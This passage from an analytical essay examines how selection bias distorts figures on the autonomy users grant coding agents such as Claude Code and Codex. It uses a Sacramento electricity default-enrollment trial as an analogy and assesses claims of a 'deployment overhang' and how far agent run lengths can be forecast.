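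It is unclear whether people will delegate other work as freely as code. Anthropic calls it an open question whether other fields will repeat software's adoption curve, and suggests that trust may grow more slowly where checking an agent's output takes significant effort. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters took up Codex quickly, which is some evidence against that suggestion, but a high share of Codex tokens doesn't show that they stopped checking its output.

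Tasks also change for people who already use the product. Johnston and colleagues estimated that 35.4% of individual Codex users made at least one request in December 2025 that would take an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026 the share was 70.2%. Data from last year's volunteers could therefore be a poor guide even to how those same people will use the product in the future.

The third premise fails in a way that makes run length especially hard to forecast. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating text, the same work would take 18 minutes, and the user would appear to grant less autonomy without having changed anything. Subagents can also shorten turns by working on parts of a task at the same time. More ambitious tasks lengthen them, as do changes like the August default.

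Early figures could understate future autonomy. Johnston and colleagues compare agents with factory electrification. Many factories first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old layout. The larger gains came later, when firms used smaller motors to rearrange the whole production process. If companies similarly reorganise their work around agents, the average employee in a few years could delegate more than today's volunteers do, so the early-adopter argument doesn't give a reliable upper limit either.

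### An electricity trial with volunteers and defaults

The easiest way to test the first premise would be to let one random group opt in, enrol another by default and compare what each group did next. Sacramento's public electricity utility did this with a new price plan between 2011 and 2013. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*.

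One of the plans charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour between 4 and 7 p.m. on twelve days each summer. The standard rate started at about 9 cents. Customers on the plan got at least a day's warning, and at other times they paid slightly less than usual. The utility invited one random group to join and enrolled everyone in another who didn't decline. A control group stayed on the standard rate and heard nothing about the plan.

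About 20% of the invited households joined, after two mailings, a notice on the door and a phone campaign. In the default group, 96% were on the plan when it began, and 89% of those who hadn't moved house were still on it at the end of the second summer. Fowlie and colleagues estimated how far each kind of household cut its electricity use during the expensive hours:

| Households on the plan | Average cut per hour |
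|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.658 kWh |
| Everyone enrolled by default | 0.330 kWh |
| Those who accepted the default but wouldn't have volunteered | 0.242 kWh |

Using the volunteers to forecast the cut among everyone enrolled by default would have given a figure twice as large as the real one. The default still saved more electricity in total because it reached many more people. Averaged over all households in each group, including those not on the plan, the cut was 0.305 kWh under the default and 0.129 kWh under the invitation.

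Fowlie and colleagues couldn't observe which households in the default group would have volunteered, so they calculated the last row by assuming that would-be volunteers responded just as strongly when enrolled automatically as they would have after signing up. Would-be volunteers would make up about 21% of the default enrollees, and 0.21 × 0.658 + 0.79 × 0.242 gives the group's average of about 0.33. If signing up itself made people try harder, the real difference between the two kinds of household is smaller than the table suggests. The forecast would still be wrong, because the default group's average doesn't depend on this assumption.

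The gap also narrowed in the second summer, when the volunteers responded less than they had in the first and the passive households responded more. This gives the first premise some support, although two summers are too few to tell whether the groups would have converged.

How much a household stood to save barely predicted whether it joined the plan, and 48% of those who declined the default would probably have had lower bills on it. Fowlie and colleagues think most people weren't paying attention, which was reasonable because the plan would have changed 96% of bills by less than $10 a month.

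Two lessons from the trial probably apply to coding agents: a default can put many people into a mode they would never have chosen, and those people may use it less intensively than the volunteers. The trial can't be used to estimate how much less, because the effort involved is different. Households had to do something to use less electricity, such as turning down the air conditioning, whereas auto mode removes prompts whether or not the user does anything. The share of actions that go ahead without a human decision could therefore rise almost as much for passive users as for volunteers. The longest turns would probably lengthen less for passive users, since somebody still has to give the agent a long task.

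Developers may also be less passive than electricity customers. A deleted database is harder to ignore than a few dollars on a bill, and developers can restore the prompts in Claude Code with one keystroke. They can also change mode as often as they like, whereas Sacramento households that left the plan couldn't return. The share of households that stayed, 89%, is therefore a weak basis for predicting how many users will keep auto mode on.

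### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes from its February study that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Selection affects the estimates of both how much autonomy models could handle and how much people give them, but in opposite directions.

If the overhang is the gap between a model's ability and the freedom a typical user gives it, using the 99.9th percentile makes it look too small, because the longest turns overstate how much freedom users normally give. Success in autonomous sessions makes the overhang look too large, because it overstates what the agent could do with the remaining work. In the invented example of experts and non-experts, the agent succeeded in 79% of autonomous sessions but would have succeeded in only 51% of the others. That example still has an overhang, because the agent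 could have completed about half of the supervised work alone. But users couldn't necessarily tell in advance which half, and letting the agent do all of it would mean accepting thousands of failures.

A short turn may not mean that the user withheld trust. If a developer asks for a one-line fix and Claude finishes it in 45 seconds, the model has used all the autonomy the task required.

Anthropic contrasts its turn lengths with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The company acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable, since METR measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. An agent that works 15 times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, well within the 42-minute turns that some users already allow. A 50% success rate is also too low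 for most unattended work. Jellyfish Research overlooks the difference between human time and model running time when it uses METR's trend to predict that agents will run for up to four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

The smooth rise in turn length is somewhat better evidence. If new abilities alone determined how long Claude ran, Anthropic would expect turn length to jump with each model release, and it didn't. That suggests existing models could already do more than people let them. But users may switch to new models gradually, which could hide a jump, as could Anthropic's use of a seven-day average and the product's daily improvements. A growing share of auto-approve sessions could also raise the percentile smoothly. The Opus 4.7 spike in the Jellyfish data suggests that some releases do cause jumps.

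Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own employees, who intervened less often between August and December 2025 while Claude succeeded more often on their hardest tasks. This shows that more freedom and better results can go together. It doesn't establish that employees gave Claude less freedom than it could handle, since they may have reduced their interventions only as much as its improvement justified. A stronger test would rerun a random sample of supervised tasks unattended, in an isolated copy of the project, and measure how many succeeded.

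The overhang is plausible because many people approve harmless commands one at a time. Its size is unknown, and it may be small for work that is hard to check.

### Proof, exposure and forecasts

Even with selection bias, the figures are sound evidence that a level of autonomy occurs, because the turns they count did happen. People let Claude Code run for more than 45 minutes between messages, so a security team would be wrong to assume that somebody will always step in within half an hour, even if those users were unusual. The figures don't prove that the long runs achieved anything or that nobody was watching.

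The figures are also useful for measuring how much autonomous activity is currently taking place that could go wrong. That count should include the volunteers. The total number of long turns matters more here than a percentile, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the example of the newcomers, the 99.9th percentile fell, but the number of turns longer than 45 minutes rose from 1,000 to 1,500 a day. In Anthropic's actual data, the user base doubled while the 99.9th percentile fell only from about 45 to 42 minutes, so the number of very long turns probably rose.

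Rare events can add up in the same way. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's API sample appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions out of just under a million. However, a count of exposure depends on complete records. Anthropic has data only on its own models, and its turn-length figures leave out scripted runs.

Selection bias distorts forecasts more than any other use of these figures. Figures from people who opted in may give a reasonable short-term forecast for similar people doing similar work. For everyone else, figures from recent joiners and people enrolled by default are a better starting point, though these will also become outdated as tasks and products change.

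OpenAI's claim that its staff preview future use can be tested. Its average engineer produced just over half of their tokens with Codex by January 2026 and more than 90% by March. Engineers in outside organisations averaged 26.8% in June, about five times their share at the start of the year. If they are on the same path, their average should pass half and then climb towards 90% within months. If it levels off well below 90%, OpenAI's staff were unusual and their use did not predict that of other engineers.
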